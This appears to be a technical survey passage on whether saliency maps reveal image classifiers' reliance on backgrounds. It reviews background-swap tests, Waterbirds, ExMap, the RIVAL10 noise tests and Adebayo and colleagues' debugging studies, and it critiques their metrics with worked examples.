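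A test with computer-drawn scenes is more convincing because it measures reliance by changing the data, rather than using only the same pair of images. The test used networks trained to recognise an object's shape while the colour of the wall behind it usually gave away the answer. At 52 points during training, it measured how much accuracy each network lost when the link between wall and shape was reversed. DECAF's evidence for the wall minus its evidence for the shape correlated at 0.936 with that loss. A score based on changing the background can thus rank networks by context reliance, at least in simple scenes, but this result doesn't show whether a saliency map could.

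### The saliency methods in DECAF's test

The six saliency methods tested were Gradient x Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Occlusion, RISE and BlurIG, which resembles Integrated Gradients but starts from a blurred image. For each method, the absolute saliency was summed over the region where the two images differ, which is essentially the background.

He then trained a predictor on the six totals and tested it on network designs it hadn't seen. Its average AUROC was 0.737. A predictor that used DECAF's components and the final difference instead of the saliency totals scored 0.862, and one that used both sets of scores reached 0.918. The saliency maps therefore contain some information about how a model responds to backgrounds, including some that DECAF's scores lack.

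The 0.737 isn't comparable with the 0.930 for evidence because it averages the AUROCs for three kinds of behaviour. These are relying on the background, switching to the class of the new background in Mixed-Next, and reacting to other disturbances of the background, such as blur or noise, when the swap has almost no effect. The three AUROCs must add up to 2.21, so the one for background reliance could be 0.95 if the other two were 0.63, or 0.60 if they were about 0.81. Pooling six methods also makes it impossible to tell whether one of them accounts for nearly all of the result.

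For the third behaviour, You reports SmoothGrad separately, at 0.635, compared with 0.878 for DECAF's fragility score. The swap has almost no effect on these pairs, so this result doesn't show whether SmoothGrad detects background reliance.

Adding up the saliency in the background is also a questionable way to score the maps, because an image with a small bird has more background to add up, whatever the model relies on. The background's region attribution, or its share of the map's total saliency minus its share of the image's area, would remove most of this effect.

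Another of You's experiments suggests that we shouldn't expect very high scores from any method. It uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with separate parts, to test how well a score ranks the parts by their effect on the prediction. When he measured each part's effect by removing it, the average rank correlation with the official results for removing the same part was 0.913. The correlation with the effect of painting over the part in other ways was only 0.324. Integrated Gradients and RISE reached 0.271 and 0.302 in that second comparison, not far below the direct measurement.

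The effect of one replacement background therefore poorly predicts the effect of another, at least for these birds. ImageNet-9 has only one Mixed-Rand background for each object, so a saliency method could score lower just because that background was unusual.

### Rankings that depend on how the image appears

You also changed how the two images emerge. In the original procedure the whole picture sharpens gradually, while in the alternative it appears patch by patch on an 8 by 8 grid. Both procedures end with the same complete images, so the final differences are also the same.

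The response magnitude rose by about 80 per cent with the patches. Evidence hardly changed, contradiction rose by about the same proportion as the magnitude, and fragility more than quadrupled. You then ranked the models by each quantity and calculated the rank correlation between the two procedures:

| Models ranked by | Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Same to Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Response magnitude | 0.17 | 0.26 |
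| Fragility | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Evidence | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Contradiction | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |

Ranking the models by how strongly they respond to the background would produce nearly unrelated orders under the two procedures. Ranking them by the final difference would produce the same order under both, because that difference doesn't depend on how the images appear.

The same problem may affect Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients, which also show the model incomplete or darkened copies of the image. You didn't test whether their rankings of models change with these choices. But if hiding patches can reorder models when the complete images stay the same, a ranking by RISE maps may partly reflect how missing patches affect each model.

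### Background information in the object's place

Using a saliency map assumes that the evidence for a prediction has a location. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) use matched pairs to examine how long this remains true inside a network. They pair each ImageNet-9 Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object in the same position. They keep only pairs in which the swap lowers the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, so that the original background in each remaining pair supported the prediction. As a check, they repeat the analysis with Only-FG in place of Mixed-Rand.

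They run both images through the network. At a chosen layer, they replace the first image's internal values at background positions with the second image's, then run the remaining layers. If the score falls as much as it did when they swapped the background in the image itself, the background's influence is still at the background positions in that layer.

Suppose the score for "bird" is 8 with the old background and 5 with the new one. If replacing the values at an early layer gives a score of 5.6, the replacement has undone 2.4 of the 3 points, or 80 per cent. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 7.7, it has undone 10 per cent. In a convolutional network, only the values at the object's positions still come from the first image at that layer, so the remaining 90 per cent of the old background's influence must have moved there.

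Wang and Lu got their main results from two other sets of composite images, using ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In 86 to 93 per cent of the pairs, the replacement lost most of its effect at some layer and didn't regain it. The median point of this loss was between 57 and 66 per cent of the way through the network.

They didn't test saliency maps, but they warn that a map may keep highlighting a region after that region has stopped controlling the prediction. The opposite error also seems possible. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, which comes well after the median point. By then, the grid cells that cover the duck may carry some of the lake's influence, and Grad-CAM would show that influence on the duck.

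*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined the class predictions that networks make at individual positions in the image. Two models based on vision transformers predicted the correct class somewhere in the background of about 90 per cent of images. Some of this may come from real scenery cues, but background patches can also pick up information from the object. A bright background in a map drawn from late layers is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on context, unless changing the background is also shown to change the prediction.

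### Similar maps from different models

The clearest published comparison between saliency maps and measured reliance across many models used noise instead of background swaps. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Paid workers outlined the objects by hand. Moayeri and colleagues added random noise to either the object or the background and recorded the model's accuracy, $a_{fg}$ with noise on the object and $a_{bg}$ with noise on the background. If noise on the object lowers accuracy more, the model presumably depends more on the object.

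The raw difference would favour fragile models, since a model that copes well with noise everywhere has little accuracy to lose. They therefore divide it by the largest difference possible at the model's average accuracy under noise, $\bar a = (a_{fg}+a_{bg})/2$, to get the relative foreground sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

RFS ranges from −1 to 1. A model with 60 per cent accuracy under object noise and 80 per cent under background noise has an RFS of 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. A more robust model with accuracies of 90 and 96 per cent has a smaller difference but a higher RFS of 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43.

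Moayeri and colleagues tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, trained in several ways, on about 5,000 test images at seven noise levels. All the models were more than 90 per cent accurate without noise, but their RFS differed widely. RFS was lowest for ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. Xiao and colleagues had also found that this kind of training didn't reduce the background gap.

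They then drew Grad-CAM maps for the same models and marked every pixel above half the maximum as bright. They compared the bright area with the object's outline by intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. If the object covers 40 cells of a grid, the bright area covers 50, and 30 cells belong to both, the result is 30/60 = 0.5.

On average, this overlap was similar across models, despite the large differences in RFS. Ranking the models by how well their Grad-CAM maps cover the object would have missed most of the differences measured by the noise test. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may not fully show a model's sensitivity.

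The result counts against this way of ranking models, but not necessarily against Grad-CAM. Setting a threshold at half the maximum discards most of the information about brightness. If the duck has a saliency of 1.0 in two models' maps, and the lake has 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other, the threshold leaves only the duck in both. Grad-CAM's coarse grid also limits the overlap for every model. Comparing the mean saliency of the object and the background would be a fairer test.

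The noise test is imperfect too, because it can understate a model's reliance on context. It measures how well a model copes with a damaged background, while a swap measures how it responds to an intact but wrong one. A model could easily recognise a noisy lake and still depend on it heavily. This is more likely because Moayeri and colleagues designed the noise to preserve the image's content. Measuring background gaps for the same models would show whether the maps disagree with both tests or only one.

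Within a single model, the maps were more useful. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background, and inspected those with the smallest difference. For ships, the maps highlighted water and coasts, and for birds, twigs and bird feeders. Both classes had also shown low foreground sensitivity in the noise test. Maps can therefore help identify which backgrounds to examine, and swapping those backgrounds can test whether the model relies on them.

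### Can maps rank models by context reliance?

Nobody has shown that saliency methods can generally rank models by their reliance on backgrounds. All five methods put the two eBAM classifiers in the right order, but those classifiers are extreme cases and predict different labels. RIVAL10's models have the same labels and differ less, so comparing them is closer to the choice a researcher usually faces. Grad-CAM's overlap with the object hardly distinguished them.

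You's 48 purpose-trained networks would make a good test. One can measure each network's background gap on ImageNet-9, and the gaps should range from about zero to more than 20 points because the networks were trained on different versions of the data. For each saliency method, one could calculate the average share of saliency that falls on the object in each network and correlate it with the gap. A good method should give a strong negative correlation, even among networks with the same training data, since merely separating the Mixed-Rand networks from the Original ones would repeat what BAM has already shown.

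Until then, a researcher who has paired images should compare the models' background gaps directly. Measuring the gap takes two runs of the model per object, while a single RISE map took 256 runs in You's experiments.

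## Backgrounds correlated with the label: Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a dataset with deliberately misleading backgrounds in its training images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) took birds from CUB, a set of photographs with the birds outlined, and sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. They pasted each bird onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest) from the Places collection.

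In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The background here is spurious, which means it predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the class. A mallard in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. A rule based only on the background would correctly label 95 per cent of the training images and half of the test images.

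Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background on which it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 in the ordinary way, and it had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0 per cent. The average stays high because they weight each test group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land, usually the worst group, make up 1.2 per cent of that set, so getting 40 per cent of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

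### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label because of how the birds were pasted onto the scenes. This correlation is a property of the dataset and doesn't depend on any model. One model trained on these images may rely on the background while another does not. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) confuses the correlation with this reliance when it says that the 95 per cent placement creates a spurious correlation in the dataset "since model tends to rely on background to predict".

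Published results show how much the two claims can differ. The table adds results from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). Each row is for a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds with the 95 per cent correlation.

| Source | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
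| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO, stopped after one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary, stronger penalty on large weights | 94.4% | 24.1% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary, without ImageNet pretraining | 88.0% | 6.9% |
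| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary, then last layer retrained | 94.2% | 92.9% |

Group DRO trains a network to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. The two networks that stopped after one pass have nearly the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies are almost 80 points apart. Even among ordinarily trained models, reliance on the background can vary widely. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the worst-group accuracy of Kirichenko and colleagues' network from 74.9 to 24.1 per cent.

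For the network in the last row, Kirichenko and colleagues took an ordinary trained network and refitted only its final layer, using held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups. The original network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

### Opposite maps for the same image

Suppose two invented models see the same mallard on the same lake. Each computes a score that is positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird", by adding a contribution from the bird to one from the background:

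| Model | Mallard | Lake | Score on the lake | Forest | Score in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 | +4 | +5 | −4 | −3 |
| Robust | +4 | +1 | +5 | −1 | +3 |

When the mallard is on the lake, both models predict "waterbird" with the same score. But a correct saliency map is brighter on the lake for the ordinary model and on the mallard for the robust one. We can't infer which map to expect from the image, the output or the bird's mask, since the mask marks where the bird is, not how the model used it.

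When the mallard is in the forest, the ordinary model wrongly predicts "landbird". A saliency map for this prediction should highlight the trees, while a map for the same model's "waterbird" score should highlight the mallard, the only thing in the picture that supports that class. So whether the map should highlight the bird depends on which class it explains, even for the same model and image.

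Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task by training networks to recognise the background, with the type of bird as the misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent when they showed the same network backgrounds without birds. The birds therefore caused some of the network's errors, and a correct saliency map for those errors would have to highlight the bird.

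### Measuring a model's reliance

For a model trained on Waterbirds, we don't know what a correct saliency map should show until someone has measured how much the model relies on the background. The easiest way to do this is to compare accuracies between groups. If a model does much better on waterbirds in front of water than on waterbirds in front of land, the background is affecting its predictions. The two groups contain different birds, but there are 642 in each, so chance differences between them should be small.

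The published average accuracies for Sagawa and colleagues' networks limit this gap enough for us to rank three of the networks by how much they rely on context, without drawing any saliency maps. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, the ordinary network must classify at least 90 per cent of waterbirds on water correctly, or its average couldn't be as high as 97.3 per cent. Its gap is therefore at least 30 points. By the same calculation, the ordinary network that stopped early has a gap of at least 70 points. The group DRO network that stopped early can't have a gap above 14 points, because all its group accuracies lie between 86 and 100 per cent.

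Worst-group accuracy alone is a less reliable measure, because a group can be difficult for reasons other than the background. Only 23 per cent of the training birds are waterbirds, and some are hard to recognise on any background. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the correlation between background and label from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 91.9 per cent, so an accuracy of 60 per cent should be compared with a figure like that rather than with 100 per cent.

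Group accuracies also don't show whether the prediction for a single image depends on its background, which is what a researcher with a saliency map of that image wants to know. Suppose a model is right on 97 per cent of waterbirds on water and would be right on 60 per cent of the same birds on land. Between 37 and 43 per cent of its predictions then depend on which background we choose, but the accuracies don't show which ones.

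To find out, one can swap the background behind the same bird, as Xiao and colleagues did for ImageNet-9, and record how much the score changes. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network each test image, then the same bird on plain grey, then the background with no bird. The scores for the two parts added up to roughly the score for the whole image, much as in the invented example. This makes the score changes from background swaps easier to interpret.

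If the bird and the background contribute additively to the score, replacing a lake with a given forest should change the score by about the same amount for every bird, even if the predicted class changes for only some of them. The change in score is therefore a better standard for judging a saliency map than a change in the predicted class.

In an ordinary network, the bird's score correlated more strongly with the full score than the background's score did. Because the test set pairs birds and backgrounds independently, the bird accounted for more of the variation in the network's output. Saying that such a model "relies on the background" can therefore be misleading. A saliency map that is brighter on the bird could be correct for many of these images, even though the background causes most of the extra errors in the mismatched groups.

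### ExMap: clustering maps to find the groups

Retraining the last layer as Kirichenko and colleagues did requires knowing which group each held-out image belongs to. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, tried to recover the groups from saliency maps instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and draw a map for every validation image. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward and divides it at each unit according to how much each input contributed.
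2. Shrink the maps and sort them into clusters of similar maps.
3. Combine each image's cluster with its class label to form a pseudo-group, such as "waterbird, cluster 2".
4. Retrain the last layer on equal numbers of images from every pseudo-group.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.8 per cent for the ordinary model and 92.5 per cent with groups inferred by clustering the network's maps. Clustering its internal features instead gave 91.7 per cent, and using the true groups gave 92.1 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the inferred groups are useful and that maps are a better basis for them than features.

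The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for this, because the backgrounds in the validation set are already balanced within each class. The set contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. The background doesn't predict the label in these images, so retraining on them should reduce reliance on the background even if the pseudo-groups are meaningless. Random clusters would still leave about as many land as water backgrounds in each class. This would explain why the true groups gave no advantage, and why a different clustering algorithm changed the result by only 0.1 points. Repeating step 4 with random clusters would show how much the maps contributed.

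CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, provides a better test. The task is to recognise blond hair. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set are men, so random clusters would preserve the correlation between hair colour and gender. ExMap raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1 to 84.4 per cent, compared with 83.3 for clustered features and 86.9 for the true groups. Some of the gain may come from balancing hair colours, but the clusters probably carry information about gender.

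Even perfect recovery of the groups wouldn't show that the maps are correct, because clustering only requires maps from different groups to look different. Replacing every saliency $e$ with $1-e$ would make each map bright where it had been dark, but the distances between maps would stay the same, and so would the clusters and the retrained model. An edge detector could also separate bamboo forests from lakes, because bamboo has more edges, even if the model ignored both backgrounds.

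Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the models on birds with the background removed. The ordinary model's average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 44.2 per cent, and the ExMap model's fell from 96.0 to 78.5. They take the smaller fall as a sign that ExMap relies less on the background. But always predicting "landbird" would give an accuracy of about 78 per cent, so without separate figures for the two classes we can't tell how well the ExMap model recognises birds.

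The result for the ordinary model also conflicts with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding. Their ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7 per cent on grey backgrounds, compared with 73.8 per cent on the composite images. Chakraborty and colleagues' model averaged 44.2 per cent, so it got at least two in five landbirds wrong. Perhaps the blank area had the same effect as water on one network but not on the other, since the training runs differed and the blank images may have too. Swapping one real background for another avoids this ambiguity.

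### Scoring maps against the bird's mask

In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used the pointing game, which measures how often a saliency map's brightest pixel falls on the bird. They drew the maps with RISE for four kinds of model: an unmodified ResNet50, a model trained with more weight on the rarer class, a model with a built-in attention module, and a model trained with their own method. Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to locate "a photo of a bird" and then penalises the classifier for being sensitive to pixels elsewhere.

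| Model | Brightest pixel on the bird | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.0% | 73.1% |
| Class weighting | 59.4% | 73.7% |
| Attention module | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Guided by language | 69.4% | 76.5% |

For the unmodified model, the figure falls to 46.5 per cent when the training backgrounds are fully predictive.

The two columns agree fairly well. The model with the lowest worst-group accuracy also has the fewest maps that peak on the bird, and the model with the highest has the most. The columns rank the models in the first two rows in opposite orders, but those models' accuracies differ by less than the usual variation between training runs. With only four models, this is limited evidence that RISE maps can rank models by context reliance.

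The 60.0 per cent is ambiguous, as pointing game results usually are, because either the model or the map could be at fault when the peak misses the bird. The unmodified model is right on 86.9 per cent of the images, averaged equally over the four groups, so wrong predictions can account for at most about a third of the misses. Swapping the background of each image would help explain the rest. If RISE is accurate, the swap should change the model's score more, relative to the bird's contribution, when the peak lies on the background.

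Petryk and colleagues want their classifier to use the bird, so a higher rate is a reasonable goal for training, but it is not a standard for judging saliency methods.

Other papers use saliency maps on Waterbirds only as illustrations. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with an objective that keeps the features of each class compact and the classes apart, then fitted a linear classifier to the features. The classifier was right on 57.1 per cent of landbirds on water and 10.9 per cent of waterbirds on land.

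These accuracies are good evidence that the model relies on context. It labelled 42.9 per cent of the landbirds on water as waterbirds, but only 10.9 per cent of the waterbirds on land. A model that didn't use the backgrounds could produce these results only if it labelled landbirds as waterbirds about four times as often as it labelled waterbirds correctly.

The maps add little to this. The paper shows one for each class, both from training images, and describes them as more sensitive to background regions than to much of the bird. They show the summed gradients of the 128 features, not the gradient of the classifier's score. A feature can respond strongly to the lake even if the classifier gives it almost no weight.

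### When a bright bird shows that the model used it

When a saliency map covers the bird, people often infer that the model used the bird. This inference is weaker the more often the method would cover the bird even if the model didn't use it.

Suppose the bird is the main evidence in 60 of 100 images and the background is in the other 40. A saliency method's map covers the bird in 57 of the 60. If it also covers the bird in 38 of the 40, as an edge detector's might, then 57 of the 95 maps that cover the bird are right. That is 60 per cent, the same as the share of all images in which the bird is the main evidence, so seeing a map that covers the bird adds no information. If the method covers the bird in only 4 of the 40, then 57 of 61 are right, or 93 per cent.

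The inference therefore holds when tests have shown that the method assigns little saliency to the bird in similar images for a model that relies on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary and retrained networks would make a demanding test of this. They predict the same labels and share every layer except the last, but their worst-group accuracies are 74.9 and 92.9 per cent, respectively. On the same images, a good method should shift saliency from the background to the bird when the retrained last layer replaces the ordinary one.

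At most, a saliency map that highlights the bird supports the claim that the model used the bird. An ordinary network can use the bird and still fail because of the background. Kirichenko and colleagues' network recognised the birds well on plain grey backgrounds but made many more mistakes when the background was typical of the other class. To show that a model doesn't rely on the background, researchers have to change the background and see whether the score changes.

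## Can maps and their readers detect a background shortcut?

In Waterbirds, 5 per cent of the training birds appear on the wrong background. By contrast, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in their training set onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, so a classifier could tell birds from dogs by the background alone. They drew saliency maps for this classifier and, in a separate experiment, asked people to judge models with the help of saliency maps.

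The two experiments test different things. A reader may approve a model even when the map contains evidence that the model relies on the background, and may reject a model for reasons unrelated to the map.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

The birds came from CUB, the source of the birds in Waterbirds, and the dogs from a set of pet photographs. There were about 5,000 of each. The classifier, a small network with five convolutional layers, was trained on 8,600 of the images. To check that it had learned the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues tested it on skies and bamboo forests without any animals. It was right 97 per cent of the time, the same as with the animals in place.

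So the background alone is enough for this classifier to predict the label. The classifier may also use the animals, because the animal and the background both predict the label perfectly in the training data, and a network can learn both. If it does, a correct map would show some saliency on the animals too. The paper reports no test with birds on bamboo and dogs on sky, which would have shown whether the classifier follows the animal or the background when they point to different labels.

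*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this ambiguity with a design closer to BAM's object classifier. It places six kinds of geometric figure on backgrounds drawn from the same distribution. The models reach about 99 per cent accuracy, so a mask of the figure is a reasonable reference for a saliency map. In the sky and bamboo images, both the object and the background could help the model classify, so the case for any reference map is weaker.

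### Two reference maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with two references. The first, here called the plain mask, is white on the whole background and black on the animal. To make the second, the weighted mask, they ran the saliency method on the background without the animal and multiplied the result by the plain mask, so each method has its own weighted mask.

They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages the results:

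$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

The test covered 15 methods, several of them variants of methods described earlier. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, while SmoothGrad takes the mean. Expected Gradients replaces the black baseline of Integrated Gradients with training images. LIME and Kernel SHAP hide parts of the image and fit a simple model to the classifier's responses. The last six methods in the table change the rules of the backward pass. Each score is an average over 190 images.

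| Method | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Deconvnet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
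| LRP-EPS | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| PatternNet | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Pattern Attribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| LRP-SPAF | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Random noise scores about 0.000003, so Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the background shortcut. They base this mainly on the weighted mask and report similar evidence for the plain one. But two methods score below 0.1 on the plain mask, and the same two score highest on the weighted mask.

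The weighted mask is a poor standard because it comes from the method under test. An edge detector doesn't use the classifier, and it produces the same map of the sky whether or not a bird is in front of it. Its map would match its own weighted mask everywhere except around the bird. If the bird covers a fifth of the image, the edge detector scores about 0.8, which is within the range in the table.

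SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad probably do well on the weighted mask because their maps are nearly black. Squaring values between 0 and 1 makes most of them very small (0.2 becomes 0.04), so the maps match a nearly black reference but not a white one.

The plain mask is fairer because it doesn't depend on any method's output. But it gives every background pixel the same importance, even though the classifier may need only a strip of sky. SSIM also penalises any speckle where the mask is uniformly white. A completely white map, which contains no information, would match the mask in every window that doesn't touch the animal. If the animal covered a fifth of the image, this map would score nearly 0.8, higher than all 15 methods, so noise is far too easy a comparison.

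In the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues also reset the upper layers of a different network, VGG16, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation, LRP-SPAF and several similar methods barely changed. These methods can hardly reflect how a network reaches its decision, yet LRP-SPAF ties for second place on the plain mask.

### The missing comparison

The scores would be easier to interpret next to those of a classifier that doesn't use the background, tested on the same images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made this comparison with a different cue, a small text tag added to one class's training images. They also measured how much a model relied on the tag by adding it to images from other classes. They counted a model as a shortcut model if this moved more than 85 per cent of those images into the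 tagged class, and as a normal model if no cue moved more than 10 per cent.

The reference map put all relevance on the tag. For classifiers of dog breeds, these were the similarities:

| Method | Shortcut model | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Gradient maps matched the shortcut reference better for the model that ignored the tag than for the model that relied on it. The other differences were small. The methods did better on hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the shortcut model and 0.46 for the normal one.

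An SSIM of 0.7 is therefore compatible with a model that doesn't use the cue. The sky and bamboo scores may be accurate for this classifier, but they don't show that the maps would have looked different if it had recognised the animals. Testing that would require a second network, trained on the same animals with the backgrounds shuffled, to see whether attribution to the background region falls. BAM's model contrast score makes the same kind of comparison for objects.

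### Aeroplanes on coasts, cats in bedrooms

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, rebuilt the setting to try three new tests of saliency methods. They were dissatisfied with the usual test, which deletes the most salient pixels and records how far the prediction falls. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, deleting the most salient 10 per cent of pixels lowered the predicted probability by at most 53 percentage points with any method, while deleting a random 10 per cent lowered it by 65. They attribute this to the strangeness of the damaged images.

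Their tests look for a trend instead:

1. They continue training a finished classifier on data in which some images have a small white square in the corner and a false label. They save copies of the network along the way. As the square gains influence over the prediction, more of its pixels should appear among the most salient 10 per cent.
2. They keep the altered network fixed and reveal the square in ten steps. Again, the salient share of the square should rise with the probability of the false label.
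3. They save copies of a network during ordinary training, without a square. The maps should change most when the network's loss changes most.

Each test yields a correlation. The first test correlates probability with coverage, which is the fraction of the square's pixels that are among the most salient in the image. For example, if a 32 by 32 image contains a square of 16 pixels, and 12 of them are among the image's 102 most salient pixels, coverage is 0.75. In an example from the paper, the correlation was 0.979 for Gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

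An edge detector would fail the first and third tests because its maps don't change when only the network changes. It could pass the second, since a growing square has more edge to highlight. The third test checks when a map changes but not whether it highlights the right place. The tests are more useful together, so He and colleagues look for methods that do well on all three. Integrated Gradients did, with average correlations of 0.82 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on CIFAR-10. A variant that averages its squared maps over noisy copies of the image did slightly better, at 0.86 and 0.71.

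To see whether these results carry over to a background shortcut, He and colleagues pasted aeroplanes onto coasts and cats onto bedrooms, with 1,000 images of each. They trained a ResNet18 on 80 per cent of them. Unlike the 2020 test, theirs included swapped backgrounds:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aeroplanes on coasts, cats in bedrooms | 96.65% |
| Cats on coasts, aeroplanes in bedrooms | 64.55% |
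| Objects alone | 58.45% |
| Scenes alone | 90.10% |

Chance accuracy is 50 per cent. According to the note above the figures, the order of the image sets gives the label, so in the second row a cat on a coast apparently counts as correct if the network predicts the label it learned for coasts. If so, the network followed the background in 64.55 per cent of the conflicts and the object in the other 35.45 per cent.

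The background clearly matters more overall, but the object matters more in too many cases to be ignored. He and colleagues nevertheless use a reference map that is white on the background and black on the object. They acknowledge that the network may use both, but argue that the most salient 10 per cent of pixels should still lie mainly on the background.

The squared variant had an SSIM of 0.8112 with this reference, compared with 0.2453 for Integrated Gradients. The variant also did better on the trend tests for this network, though He and colleagues give no figures. They conclude that the trend tests agree with the debugging result and that the variant is the more promising method for finding the shortcut.

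The agreement is weak evidence because it concerns only one pair of methods, and two unrelated tests would rank the same method higher half the time by chance. He and colleagues had implemented ten methods, so correlating the trend results with SSIM across all ten would have been much more informative.

In the example maps from He and colleagues, the variant marks the blue sky, while Integrated Gradients marks both the sky and the aeroplane. They count marking the aeroplane as a mistake, but if the network follows the object in a third of the conflicts, the aeroplane may well have contributed to the prediction.

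The scores also conflict with those from 2020, when Integrated Gradients matched the plain mask best (0.70) and SmoothGrad Squared matched it worst (0.06). The two papers used different squared methods, networks and images. Still, the ranking reversed so completely that it is little help in choosing a method for a third network.

A better trend test would vary the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) does this for methods that assign importance to named concepts instead of pixels. It adds a coloured block to between 0 and 100 per cent of each class's training images, in steps of 10, and trains a separate classifier at each step. As the classifiers come to rely on the block, their accuracy on clean images falls, and the importance of the real concepts should fall with it. On CelebA, one method showed a correlation of −0.84 instead of the expected strong positive one, because its values rose sharply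 as accuracy collapsed. Repeating the series with skies instead of blocks would test pixel maps across a range of context reliance.

### Would you sell this model?

For their study of readers, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning. Participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely").

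The model was not the bird and dog classifier but a ResNet50 trained on ten breeds. In the shortcut version, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test images had the same backgrounds. These are the ratings:

| Maps shown | Normal model: mean (median) | Shortcut model: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 (4) | 2.35 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
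| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 (3) | 3.05 (3) |

The answers for the shortcut model varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as uncertain about this model, since they rejected other faulty models much more firmly, including one trained on random labels and one with a reset final layer.

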